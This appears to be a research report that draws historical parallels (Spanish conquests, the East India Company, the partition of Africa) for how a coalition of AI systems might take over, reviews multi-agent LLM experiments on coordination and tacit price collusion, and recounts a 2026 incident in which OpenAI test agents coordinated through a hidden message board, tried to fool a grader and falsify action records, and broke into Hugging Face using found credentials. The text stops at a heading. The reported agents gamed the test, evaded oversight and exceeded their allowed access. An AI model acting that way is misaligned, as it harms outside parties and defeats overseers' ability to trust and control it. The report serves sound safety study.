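In 1641 the Spanish and the Mapuche made peace at Quillín, with the Bío-Bío River as the effective frontier. Historians disagree about whether the treaty recognized Mapuche sovereignty. José Bengoa compares it to an agreement between sovereign states and notes that a 1740 collection of Spain's treaties included it. Machuca Sierra and Gloël, in *El Parlamento de Quilín de 1641*, compared Spanish–Mapuche agreements from 1593 to 1647 and found the same demands for obedience to the king throughout, and no explicit recognition of Mapuche sovereignty. They are probably right about the legal language. But Spain did not govern most of the land south of the river, and the Mapuche stayed independent until Chile and Argentina conquered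 them in 1883.

The last Maya kingdom fell in 1697. Its people, the Itza, had their capital on a lake island in what is now northern Guatemala, and Cortés passed through in 1525 without trying to take it. Forest and distance protected the Itza, who took in refugees from Spanish-ruled Yucatán and killed some of the missionaries and soldiers who came to convert or subdue them. In the 1690s their ruler began negotiating submission to the Spanish, but rival nobles opposed it. The governor of Yucatán, who was competing with Spaniards from Guatemala to reach the lake, then built a warship there and stormed the island.

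The Itza are weaker evidence than the Mapuche that defenders could resist. Their country had no gold or silver, and for most of those 172 years the Spaniards made little effort to conquer it.

### Guests of stronger rulers

Jason Sharman, co-author of the history of company-states, thinks failures like these were more typical than exceptional. In *Empires of the Weak*, he argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the nineteenth century. The armies of massed musketeers and pikemen that transformed war in Europe hardly ever fought overseas, where Europeans relied on tiny expeditions. As StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion* summarizes his case, Europeans built large land empires only in the Americas, where disease mattered more than weapons. In Africa and Asia they mostly held small coastal footholds, while the Ottomans,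 Mughals and Chinese conquered far more territory.

Europeans could keep many of those footholds only because local rulers let them. A trading company that wanted a warehouse in Surat or Hugli asked permission, paid customs and treated officials with respect. According to the publisher's summary of *Empires of the Weak* at the London Review Bookshop, Europeans dominated the sea largely by default, because the great land powers took little interest in it.

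The best reply to Sharman is that he underrates Europe's advantages. The New York Journal of Books review of *Empires of the Weak* contrasts the book with the work of the economic historian Philip Hoffman, who argued that constant rivalry pushed European states to improve their guns and warships, while a ruler who already dominated his region had less reason to. Europeans were also better at borrowing. By the 1790s the English company had more revenue than any other power in India, and it used that money, along with the Royal Navy, to defeat Mysore. The Mughals and Marathas also took some interest in the sea. They fought over western India's ports, and Yaqut Khan's fleet nearly took Bombay from the English.

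Sharman seems right about the period before 1750, and his critics seem right about the decades after it. The East India Company apologised to one Mughal emperor in 1690 and was collecting taxes for another in 1765. A state that can safely tolerate weak outsiders in its territory may not get much warning before they become a threat.

If Hoffman is right that rivalry made Europeans better armed, then their divisions were partly a source of strength, even when they hurt particular campaigns.

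### Seven rivals divide a continent

In 1870 Europeans ruled about a tenth of Africa, mostly near the coasts and in the far north and south. By 1914 they ruled about nine-tenths. Britain, France, Germany, Belgium, Portugal, Italy and Spain all took part, and none of them commanded the others. This is the closest historical case to a joint takeover by rivals.

The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, invited thirteen other governments to a conference in Berlin that ran from November 1884 to February 1885. No African ruler attended. The delegates agreed on free trade in the Congo basin and on two rules for new claims on the African coast. A state that took territory or declared a protectorate had to notify the others so that they could object. If it occupied territory, it also had to keep enough authority there to protect existing rights and trade, a rule that became known as effective occupation.

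Governments settled most borders after the conference, usually in agreements between two of them. The conference itself did not divide up the continent, contrary to popular belief. An officer or a company agent would travel inland and persuade a ruler to put his mark on a treaty, which the ruler might understand differently from the visitor. The visitor's government would then announce the claim and send troops. When two claims met, diplomats in Europe drew a line between them, often through places that neither side had seen.

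These arrangements came under strain in 1898, when a small French force occupied Fashoda, a fort in the swamps of the upper Nile, and a much larger force under the British general Herbert Kitchener arrived to claim it. The two commanders left the matter to their governments. France withdrew, and the following year the two countries agreed on a boundary. France could accept the loss because it had gained a great deal elsewhere and did not want a European war over Fashoda.

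The rival colonial powers had a large advantage over most of their opponents. Quinine protected them from malaria, steamboats carried them up the rivers, and machine guns let small units defeat armies. At Omdurman, in Sudan, Kitchener's army killed about 10,000 opponents in one morning and lost fewer than fifty men. Around two-thirds of his army was Egyptian or Sudanese. All the colonial powers relied on African soldiers, and on African rulers who hoped to use a European ally against a neighbour.

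The powers also tried to keep modern weapons out of African hands. In 1890 they agreed in Brussels to restrict arms sales across most of the continent. Dealers and governments often ignored the agreement, but few African rulers managed to equip a large army with up-to-date rifles.

#### Adwa

Menelik II of Ethiopia was one of those who did. In 1889 he signed a treaty with Italy whose Italian text made his country an Italian protectorate, while the Amharic text only allowed him to use Italy's diplomatic services. He rejected the Italian reading and bought rifles and cannon from France, Russia and, for a time, Italy. He also won over regional rulers who might have stayed out of the war with Italy. Italy had courted one of them, Mengesha of Tigray, as a counterweight to Menelik, but he fought on Menelik's side.

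Menelik brought about 100,000 men north against an Italian army of about 18,000, nearly half of them from Eritrea, Italy's colony on the Red Sea. He could not feed so many for long, so the Italian general, Oreste Baratieri, had good reason to wait. But the prime minister kept demanding a victory by telegram from Rome. On the night of 29 February 1896 Baratieri advanced towards Adwa in separate columns, which lost touch with one another in the mountains. Menelik's army defeated them one by one the next day and killed about 6,000 men.

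Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October but kept Eritrea. It invaded again in 1935, with aircraft and poison gas, and ruled Ethiopia until 1941.

Kokotajlo wondered why no local ruler had exploited the conquistadors' divisions and prevailed. Menelik did exploit divisions among Europeans, and he succeeded because he bought their weapons without needing their soldiers. He was also a conqueror, and roughly doubled his territory while Europeans divided up the rest of the region.

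### The cases compared

| Case | Divisions among the invaders | Arbiter or shared rules | Local allies | Years | Outcome | Who kept the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Cortés against the governor of Cuba | Spanish Crown | Tlaxcala, many subject cities | 1519–21 | Won | Crown, some Spaniards |
| Peru | Civil wars among the Spaniards | Spanish Crown | Cañari, Huanca, Inca factions | 1532–72 | Won | Crown, surviving settlers |
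| Portuguese ports in Asia | Rival captains | Portuguese Crown | Timoji, foreign merchants | 1507–15 | Took ports only | Crown and its officials; the Dutch later took several ports |
| English company against the Mughals | Bengal, Bombay, Madras and London at odds | Royal charter | Few | 1686–90 | Lost | Mughal Empire |
| English company in India | Presidencies against each other and London | Charter, Parliament | Sepoys, bankers, princes | 1757–1849 | Won | Shareholders and employees, then Britain |
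| Chile | Colonists against Crown and missionaries over forced labour | Spanish Crown | Indigenous auxiliaries | 1536–1641 | Stalled | Mapuche, until 1883 |
| Itza Maya | Yucatán against Guatemala | Spanish Crown | Maya from Yucatán | 1525–1697 | Won late | Spanish Crown |
| Ethiopia | Rome against its general; other powers armed Menelik | Treaties between states | Eritrean soldiers | 1895–96 | Lost | Ethiopia, until 1936 |
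| Partition of Africa | Seven competing states | Berlin rules, treaties | African soldiers and rulers | c. 1880–1914 | Won almost everywhere | European states, mostly until the 1950s–70s |

In every case, the invaders quarrelled among themselves and had an arbiter or some shared rules, so neither feature separates the winners from the losers.

Local allies partly explain why some conquests succeeded and others failed. The invaders who took the largest states had partners with armies or money of their own, while the English East India Company had almost none when it went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686. But the Spaniards in Chile and the Italians in Ethiopia also had many local soldiers, and they still failed. Divisions among the defenders probably mattered as much. Many people in the Aztec and Inca empires wanted those empires to fall, while Menelik persuaded most of his Ethiopian rivals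 to fight beside him.

### United where it mattered?

Kokotajlo's suggestion that the conquistadors were "united in the ways that mattered" is hard to test, because any group that won could count as united enough. It would be easier to test if we specified which ties matter before looking at who won. The obvious candidates are a common crown, law, religion and home market.

The evidence is strongest for the role of the crown. It did not stop Spaniards from killing each other in Peru, but it gave the losers a way to return to allegiance. The same thing happened in Bombay, where an English officer, Richard Keigwin, arrested the Company's governor in 1683 and claimed to rule on behalf of King Charles II. When a flotilla with a royal commission arrived the next year, he surrendered in exchange for a pardon.

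Law protected what the conquerors gained. A share in the English company or an encomienda in Peru was worth nothing unless a government recognised it. In Africa, treaties between governments gave some of the same protection.

Religion seems to have mattered less. Some of the soldiers who deserted at Bombay converted to Islam, and Christian officers drilled the Marathas' infantry. Gonzalo Guerrero, a shipwrecked Spaniard, married into a Maya family and refused to join Cortés in 1519. According to Spanish accounts, he later died fighting for the Maya.

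The home market provided credit, recruits and buyers for what the conquerors took. Kokotajlo stresses that they largely won without support from home. It is broadly true that they won without royal armies, but private recruits kept coming, and Cortés and Pizarro would have struggled without them.

All four ties were also present in some of the failed conquests. The Spaniards in Chile had the same king, law, church and market as those in Peru. The ties therefore cannot explain why invaders won, though they help explain why infighting among the invaders so rarely let the defenders win.

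The partition of Africa suggests that looser ties can be enough if the invaders are much stronger than their opponents. The colonial powers had no common ruler, and their ties needed to last only until they had taken most of the land. After they went to war with each other in 1914, Germany lost its African colonies to Britain, France, Belgium and South Africa rather than to the people who lived there.

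### What carries over to AI systems

The closest match for today's AI systems may be the English East India Company before 1757, when it operated on its hosts' territory and depended on their permission. AI systems run on hardware that people own, power and repair. The Mughals could hurt the Company by arresting its merchants and closing its warehouses, and people can likewise cut off an AI's electricity or network access. The conquistadors were harder to cut off because they could seize food and keep marching. But Aurangzeb let the Company back in partly because its trade was valuable, and people may hesitate to switch off AI systems that earn them a lot of money.

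AIs that still needed human workers would also have to win some of them over, as the Spaniards did. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* points out that Cortés relied heavily on terror to bring wavering groups to his side, and that AIs that needed human help might do the same. An AI that could easily overpower everyone would not need to recruit people this way.

Copying favours the AIs, which could replace their losses much faster than Charnock could replace the men who died of fever. But defenders can copy too. The Mapuche acquired horses, which had been a Spanish advantage, and used them against the Spaniards. Similarly, people who obtained a rival system's weights could run it themselves. The comparison fails if the system is misaligned, because it might keep working for the side it was taken from, which a captured horse would not do.

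AIs also have no home country, so they would lack what seems to have best held the conquistadors together, a distant authority that all sides recognised and that could pardon the losers. AIs from different companies could take ordinary disputes to human courts, but those courts couldn't settle who gets what once they had lost their power. The AIs would need a substitute, such as the jointly built successor described earlier. The lack of such an authority is the largest gap in the analogy, and it makes a loose coalition of AIs look more fragile than the conquistadors were.

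People would also have AI of their own, which would make them more like Menelik than Moctezuma. Whether that would help depends on the systems' loyalty. Menelik's rifles came from his enemy's neighbours, and some from the enemy itself, but his soldiers could still use them against that enemy. A defender's AI, however, might refuse to fight or might join the other side.

Finally, people today know these precedents, so the gap in experience that Kokotajlo thinks helped the conquistadors should be much smaller with AI, although AIs can read the same histories. Knowing what had happened to others did not always help. By 1790 the Marathas and the ruler of Hyderabad had watched the Company take over Bengal, but still joined it against Mysore because Mysore was the nearer threat.

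### How much nine cases can prove

The conquests of Mexico, India and Africa are counterexamples to the claim that invaders must be united to conquer larger societies. They also show that the defenders' total strength is a poor guide to the outcome if the defenders do not act together.

Kokotajlo's three cases do not show how likely such a conquest is. If each expedition had only a 37% chance of success, three independent expeditions would all succeed about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so even three wins out of three would be compatible with fairly poor odds. There were also other attempts besides these three. Counting the wins in the table would not give a success rate either, because the table mixes famous victories with failures chosen to balance them.

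The cases are not independent, either. Pizarro copied Cortés, de Soto had served under Pizarro, and four of the nine involve the Spanish Crown. It is also easy to find an explanation that fits all the cases, because there are so few of them and they differ in so many ways. Kokotajlo says his examples prove nothing about AI, though he finds them suggestive.

A fairer historical test would list every expedition that set out to conquer a larger society before looking at the results. For Spain, the list could start with the licences the Crown issued, including the one for Florida that Narváez took with him in 1527.

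## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can run the same group of AI agents hundreds of times, with and without a leader, whereas historians can't rerun the siege of Tenochtitlan without the Tlaxcalans. Most of these experiments are small and have nothing to do with seizing power, but they test abilities that a coalition of AIs would need, such as settling on one course of action and keeping agreements when members could gain by cheating.

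### Agreement without a leader

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how AI agents settle on an arbitrary convention, such as which side of the road to drive on, when nobody is in charge. They ran groups of 24 copies of one language model and repeatedly paired two members at random. Each member of the pair chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see the results of its own last five games, but its instructions did not mention a wider group.

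Groups of agents settled on a single letter with all four models tested. Copies of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 15 rounds to agree, and copies of the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agreed about as fast as small ones. None of the agents was trying to set a standard for the group. In a simpler version with two letters, an agent almost always kept its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, which was enough for the group to agree.

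The groups also developed preferences that their members did not start with. When choosing between Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory of earlier games picked M 50.8% of the time, which is close enough to an even split to be chance. By its third game, it picked M 56.3% of the time. Each success with M made M more likely in later games, so groups tended to settle on it. Someone who tested a single agent before releasing thousands of copies would have missed this preference.

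#### How many agents can flip a group

Flint Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had agreed on one letter and added a committed minority of agents that always used the other. An earlier experiment with human players had found that a minority of about 25% could win over the rest. For AI agents, the figure depended on the model and on which letter the group had agreed on. With Llama 3, one committed agent in a group of 48, about 2%, was enough. With Llama 2, overturning the more popular letter took 16 agents out of 24, or 67%. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the less popular letter without any committed agents.

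In a follow-up, *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found equally large differences with four other models and a wider set of words. They calculated the tipping points for large populations with a mathematical model, which they checked against simulations. In groups running a version of DeepSeek, committed agents making up 3% of a group could replace the first word of one pair with the second, but the reverse change needed more than 63%. Another pair was nearly balanced, with tipping points of 21% and 29%.

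A minority could sometimes save effort by moving the group in two steps. If it was too small to replace word A with word B directly, it might first shift the group to word C and then to B. Fewer than one in ten of these two-step changes took less total effort than the direct change, but a few established words that no direct attempt could.

These results suggest that a small minority might sometimes steer a whole group. In large populations the share needed stays about the same as the group grows, so at the 3% threshold it would take about 30,000 committed agents to flip a group of a million. If a group habitually reported suspicious requests to humans, for example, an attacker might add agents that never reported anything, and a developer might add agents that always did. Habits of that kind are very different from choices between letters, though. An agent that switches from Q to M risks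 nothing, while an AI that joins a revolt may be shut down, and in Granovetter's model of a riot that risk keeps most people waiting.

#### When conventions clash

AI agents can fail to coordinate when they have learned different conventions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report led by Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a test in which two GPT-3.5 models had to make way for emergency vehicles. One had been trained on American rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated encounters, while models without this training failed in two.

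The report calls this miscoordination, a failure among agents that all want the same thing. It uses "conflict" for cases where agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as competing firms fixing their prices. A joint takeover by AIs would be collusion. To succeed, the AIs would have to avoid miscoordination and, if their goals differed, conflict as well.

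### What a team costs

Even agents with the same goal often work badly together. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven popular software frameworks for running AI agents as a team. They noted that such teams often do barely better than a single agent on standard tests. Six people read transcripts to find out what went wrong, and the later version of the study covers more than 1,600. The researchers identified 14 kinds of failure. Some failures came from a badly designed team and some from not checking the result. Roughly a third came from poor coordination between agents, such as one agent ignoring what another had told it.

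These failures do not show what a leader contributes, because the frameworks differed in many other ways. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a more controlled comparison. They gave the same tools and instructions to single agents and to four kinds of team:

- in independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program put their answers together
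- in decentralised teams, every agent discussed the task with every other until they reached a consensus
- in centralised teams, one agent handed out the work and checked it
- hybrid teams had a leader but also let members talk directly.

A revised version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, team and type of task. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows average success rates for all six types of task together and for the two where teams made the most difference. A turn is one round of reasoning and response.

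| | All tasks | Turns per task | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Independent team | 37.0% | 11.4 | about 55% | 17.0% |
| Decentralised team | 47.7% | 26.1 | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| Centralised team | 46.3% | 27.7 | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Hybrid team | 45.2% | 44.3 | 60.4% | 34.6% |

Decentralised teams did about as well on average as teams with a leader, and neither did noticeably better than a single agent. Independent teams, whose members could not talk to each other, did clearly worse. The type of task mattered far more than how the team was organised. Agents analysing a company could divide up its official filings, the news and its operations, then combine their findings. In Minecraft, a video game in which players build things from raw materials, each step depended on the one before. A single agent making a wall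 looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check supplies that all of them could already see.

A leader did help to contain mistakes. By one estimate, based on the extra work that coordination failures caused, errors multiplied 17.2 times in independent teams, 7.8 times in decentralised ones and 4.4 times in centralised ones. The share of tasks that ended in failure rose much less, by 10 to 30%. But a small mistake could matter more to a conspiracy than to a financial report, because it might expose the whole plan.

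Teams also helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. Once one agent could succeed about 45% of the time, adding others usually made the results worse. This was the study's most reliable statistical finding. More capable AIs may still need allies, though, because in most takeover scenarios AIs join forces when each controls a system the others can't run, such as the power grid or the banks, rather than to save effort.

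#### Would a real coalition pay the same price?

Kim and colleagues gave a team the same total computation as a single agent, about 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt on average. Four agents therefore had about 1,200 tokens each, and every message left fewer for thinking. This is a fair way to compare uses of a fixed amount of computation. But AIs that already run on separate computers would each bring their own computation to a coalition, so the experiment probably overstates how much communicating would reduce their capacity to think.

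The decentralised teams had no leader, but their designers had given them a common task and a procedure for reaching a consensus. This report counts any group that follows one agreed procedure as having a unified command, so these teams had one. The experiment shows that agents can work together without a leader, but it doesn't show that they can do so without shared rules.

Mixing stronger and weaker models did little harm in the decentralised teams. In a trial of 13 mixed teams on web research, those without a leader scored two percentage points higher than teams of only the stronger model, while those with one scored 12.6 points lower. This is weak evidence that a coalition of unequal AIs might do better by deliberating together than by appointing a commander.

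### Newer tests of teamwork

Experiments from 2026 mostly confirm that working together has drawbacks. In *CooperBench*, Khatua and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents different features to add to the same program. The features could be built separately but might clash. Over more than 600 such tasks, the pairs succeeded on average 30% less often than a single agent that did both jobs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites another comparison from the same year, in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams at a much lower cost.

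A lack of messages caused only a minority of the pairs' trouble. As *AECP* (2026) summarises the findings, some agents never exchanged the information they needed, but others ignored plans their partner had told them about, or failed to make a promised change that their partner was relying on. These agents had no reason to cheat. In a coalition with real stakes, however, an AI whose partner broke a promise would have trouble telling whether the failure was deliberate, and might respond to a lapse as if it were a betrayal.

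Tests like these exaggerate how often agents interfere with each other, because researchers choose tasks where interference is likely. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) says so about its own two-agent coding tasks, which it presents as a way to diagnose failures rather than measure how common they are.

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) reports much better results for larger groups. She compared several ways of organising groups of 4 to 256 agents. In one, a coordinator assigned all the roles. In another, the agents worked in a fixed order, and each saw what the earlier ones had finished before choosing its own role or deciding to sit out. In a third, all the agents chose at the same time, knowing only what roles others had taken in past tasks.

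Groups of eight agents running GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.72 when they worked one after another, 0.64 under a coordinator and 0.50 when they all chose at once, on a scale from 0.25 to 1. Working one after another also beat using a coordinator with 16 agents running the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.88 to 0.77), and with two Chinese models. Agents that chose at once often took the same role because they could not see what the others were doing. Under a coordinator, everyone depended on one agent's plan, which was not always good.

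Groups of 256 agents did as well as groups of 64. But the tasks in that comparison were simple, with three to five steps, and about 45% of the agents in the largest groups did not take part. The study also used a language model to grade the work, which is less reliable than checking whether a program runs. It provides stronger evidence that agents can organise themselves than it does that hundreds of agents can do something a few could not.

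Agents that worked in order did better because they could see what others had finished. A coalition hiding from humans might have to give this up, because work that its members could inspect would also be easier for humans to find. It would then be more like the group whose members all chose at once, which did worst.

Letting agents choose their own roles also helped only the more capable models. In Dochkina's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better when agents chose their roles than when roles were assigned, while GLM-5, one of the Chinese models, did worse. If this pattern holds, results from 2024 and 2025 may understate how well current agents can manage without a leader.

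### When cheating pays

The agents in each of these teams shared a goal. Agents with different interests have to resist taking more than their share, and early models were bad at this. In GovSim, a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, groups of agents shared a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. The lake began with 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents left at the end of each month doubled, up to the original amount. If they caught more than half, the stock shrank. Of the 15 models tested, the best kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. When one agent started taking too much, others often did the same.

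The agents in each GovSim group were copies of one model, but sharing weights did not stop them from ruining each other. Each copy looked after its own catch, like the selfish copies discussed earlier.

Some models cooperated much better than others. Vallinder and Hughes tested this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) with a game in which an agent could give up some of its resources so that another received twice as much. The most successful agents passed their strategies to the next generation. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations, while groups of GPT-4o agents did not. A model's training therefore seems to affect how well its copies cooperate, at least in games of this kind.

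Models can also behave differently when they are told they are playing with copies of themselves. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models choose how much to contribute to a common pot that benefited all the players. They told some models that the other players were AI agents and others that the other players were copies of themselves. The mention of copies changed how much the models contributed, but the effect depended on their other instructions, so the models were not simply favoring their copies.

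Cooperation can also break down easily. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had models play simple games against each other for ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated with a cooperative partner, but it never cooperated again after the partner defected once. It also did poorly in a game where both players wanted to make the same choice but each preferred a different one. Two people can solve this by taking turns, but GPT-4 usually failed to. A coalition of such agents might therefore break up after a single misunderstanding, and its members might have trouble dividing anything they won.

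In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, summarised by Hammond and colleagues, AI agents ran eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated disputes in some way, and arms races developed even when the countries began on neutral terms. This suggests that a stable alliance of AIs would be harder to maintain, though the models may partly have been imitating stories about war. Conflict between AIs could still harm people living in the countries involved.

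All of these models are now old. More capable ones should be better at working out that overfishing ruins everyone, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI improves. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion. Those problems come from agents' goals rather than a lack of skill, and they could get worse.

### High prices without an agreement

Price-setting experiments come closer to the kind of cooperation a takeover would involve, because the agents gain at the expense of outsiders. In a competitive market, a shop that charges too much loses customers to its rivals. But if all the shops keep their prices high, they make more money and customers pay more.

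In a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, simple learning programs each set the price of one product and learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. The programs could not exchange messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they learned to charge more than competing sellers normally would. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and then both gradually returned to the higher level. The price war cost the first program more than it had briefly gained by undercutting.

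Language models did not need the enormous number of practice rounds that those programs did. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar simulated market. Each agent could see past prices and leave notes for itself but could not write to its rival. The agents had instructions to earn long-run profits but none to collude. They soon settled on prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high the prices went. In their notes, the agents expressed concern about avoiding price wars.

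This is the clearest experimental case of AI agents acting together against a third party without having a leader, communicating or being told to do so. It falls between a coalition and parallel action, where AIs anticipate each other without making contact. It also shows that harmless-sounding goals can be enough to produce this behavior, since every agent was doing what its owner had asked.

But a market makes such cooperation unusually easy, because each seller can see at once if the other has cheated, can punish it in the next round, and will survive being cheated. The final stages of a takeover would be more like the duel between Fearon's gunslingers, where whoever is shot first may not survive to retaliate. An agent that keeps prices high for 300 rounds might therefore still attack its partner near the end of a takeover.

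The two sellers in these experiments also needed no one else's cooperation to keep prices high. With more sellers, each has more to gain by undercutting the rest, and it is harder to tell who started, which is one reason cartels of many firms tend to fail. Customers in the simulation could respond only by buying less, not by complaining to a regulator or rewarding a seller for exposing the arrangement.

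### The missing opponent

No experiment of this kind has included an institution that opposes the agents. In GovSim, no one defended the fish, and in the naming games, no one tried to keep the agents from agreeing. Real governments and companies would watch the agents, cut off their computers, offer rewards to informers and change the rules after a first attempt. A group that coordinates well when left alone may fail under that pressure. But a common enemy can also hold a group together, as it did in Mexico, so an opponent might make some groups of AIs more united.

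The DeepMind experiment described earlier comes a little closer, because some agents reported the cheats. But nobody read the reports, so the cheats had no reason to hide from the organisers or silence the whistleblowers, and the whistleblowers never learned whether reporting worked.

The agents' goals also came from the researchers. An agent told to maximise points is obeying a human, even when it betrays another agent. Its behaviour is some evidence of how well it could cooperate for a purpose of its own, but not of whether it has one. The low stakes also limit what we can infer about the agents' own goals. A model that shares fish fairly in a game might not share control of a country, and one that defects might be playing the part it thinks the researchers want.

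Short experiments also cannot show whether agents would keep cooperating over long periods. Two agents that finish a coding task within an hour, for example, do not have to keep a promise for a year while their developer retrains one of them. Most experiments begin with agents that have not interacted before, whereas the systems in Christiano's scenario have worked alongside one another throughout the economy and have had plenty of time to learn which of them ignore misconduct.

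Researchers could test much of this safely by giving agents from several developers different goals and separate parts of a simulated company, so that no agent could take control of it alone. Human overseers, with AI assistants of their own, could inspect the agents, shut some of them down and offer a reward to any agent that informed on the others. The researchers could then vary, one at a time, the number of lineages, the size of the reward, how long the overseers take to respond, and whether the winners can cheat each other afterwards. If groups from several lineages still took control against overseers who responded quickly and kept their promises, that would be much stronger evidence than the results of the naming or pricing games. If the groups usually broke up, it would be worth testing whether groups of more capable models did too.

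## What deployed AI systems have done together

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents internally and had meant to keep them apart from each other and from the internet. Nobody had told them to attack an outside company. OpenAI calls this the most severe activity of its kind that it has found from its models in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The attack is also the best-documented case of AI agents acting together against an institution that could respond.

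### Impossible tasks and a message board

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a practice target with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident were among them.

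The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and that the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

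OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how, in May, agents in a training run began leaving notes for one another in an internal software store. The agents had no approved way to contact each other, but they could all install software from the store. Heavy use by agents crashed it on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the notes, and restarted its tests on 7 July.

Late on 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a new request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

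### How a common plan formed

Within hours, the agents with impossible tasks had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the target. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that the grader would inspect their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. Although their tasks were separate, they all needed a way to make cheating look legitimate, and a trick that worked for one agent would probably work for the rest.

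The agents were wrong about the grader, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained their flags. They could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

Instead, the agents started several joint projects. Some built easier versions of the targets, some tried to falsify the record of their actions, and some tried to find out how the grader worked. A lone agent could not have done some of this work. For example, an agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it never sees what the grader does next. But it could arrange for information to reach the other agents after its run ended.

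Some agents took part in experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing. According to METR, recruiters looked for agents near the end of their budgets and pressed them to volunteer. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others.

The attack on Hugging Face began when agents searching for information about the grader thought the site might hold records of earlier test runs. One agent found working credentials on 10 July and gained limited access early the next morning. After a second agent confirmed the result, hundreds dropped their other projects. Of 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% joined the attack.

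This resembles the threshold cascades described earlier, except that these agents risked very little by joining. They saw others taking part without being stopped, and many had tasks they could not complete honestly anyway.

### Whether any agent led

No agent commanded the whole group, but several organised large parts of it. On 9 July, an agent with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget took over the founder's notes. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to this organiser.

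The organiser played only a small part in the attack on Hugging Face, where other agents took over dividing up the work. METR identified eleven main coordinators.

The coordinators had no obvious way to punish disobedience. The agents developed their own rules, under which one could claim a job, ask the others to wait, or veto a plan. These rules often worked. In one case OpenAI describes, agents waited because a coordinator had asked them to. But one agent complained that a peer was blocking a shared channel and had ignored requests to pause, and another announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted in another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

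On the scale of command set out earlier, this was closer to a loose coalition than a unified command. Agents followed organisers when they saw a reason to, and different organisers mattered on different days.

### What the agents were after

According to early accounts, the agents were trying to steal the test answers. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions. METR later concluded that most were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. It had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand or reach the grader, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. METR did not check these labels carefully, and it thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI still describes the search for solutions as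 a primary cause.

On either account, the agents sought control of Hugging Face only as a way to get a passing grade. But 66 of the 100 agents also showed an interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure more generally. Some reasoned that such access would help the group even if it did nothing for their own tasks. This is power-seeking in the sense used earlier, though the agents started out only trying to pass a test.

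The grading may have encouraged the agents to cheat. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, examined the scoring with two co-authors. They concluded that an agent that could not solve its task received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting. An agent that expected to fail could therefore try to cheat without risking a lower mark.

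### Few refusals and no informers

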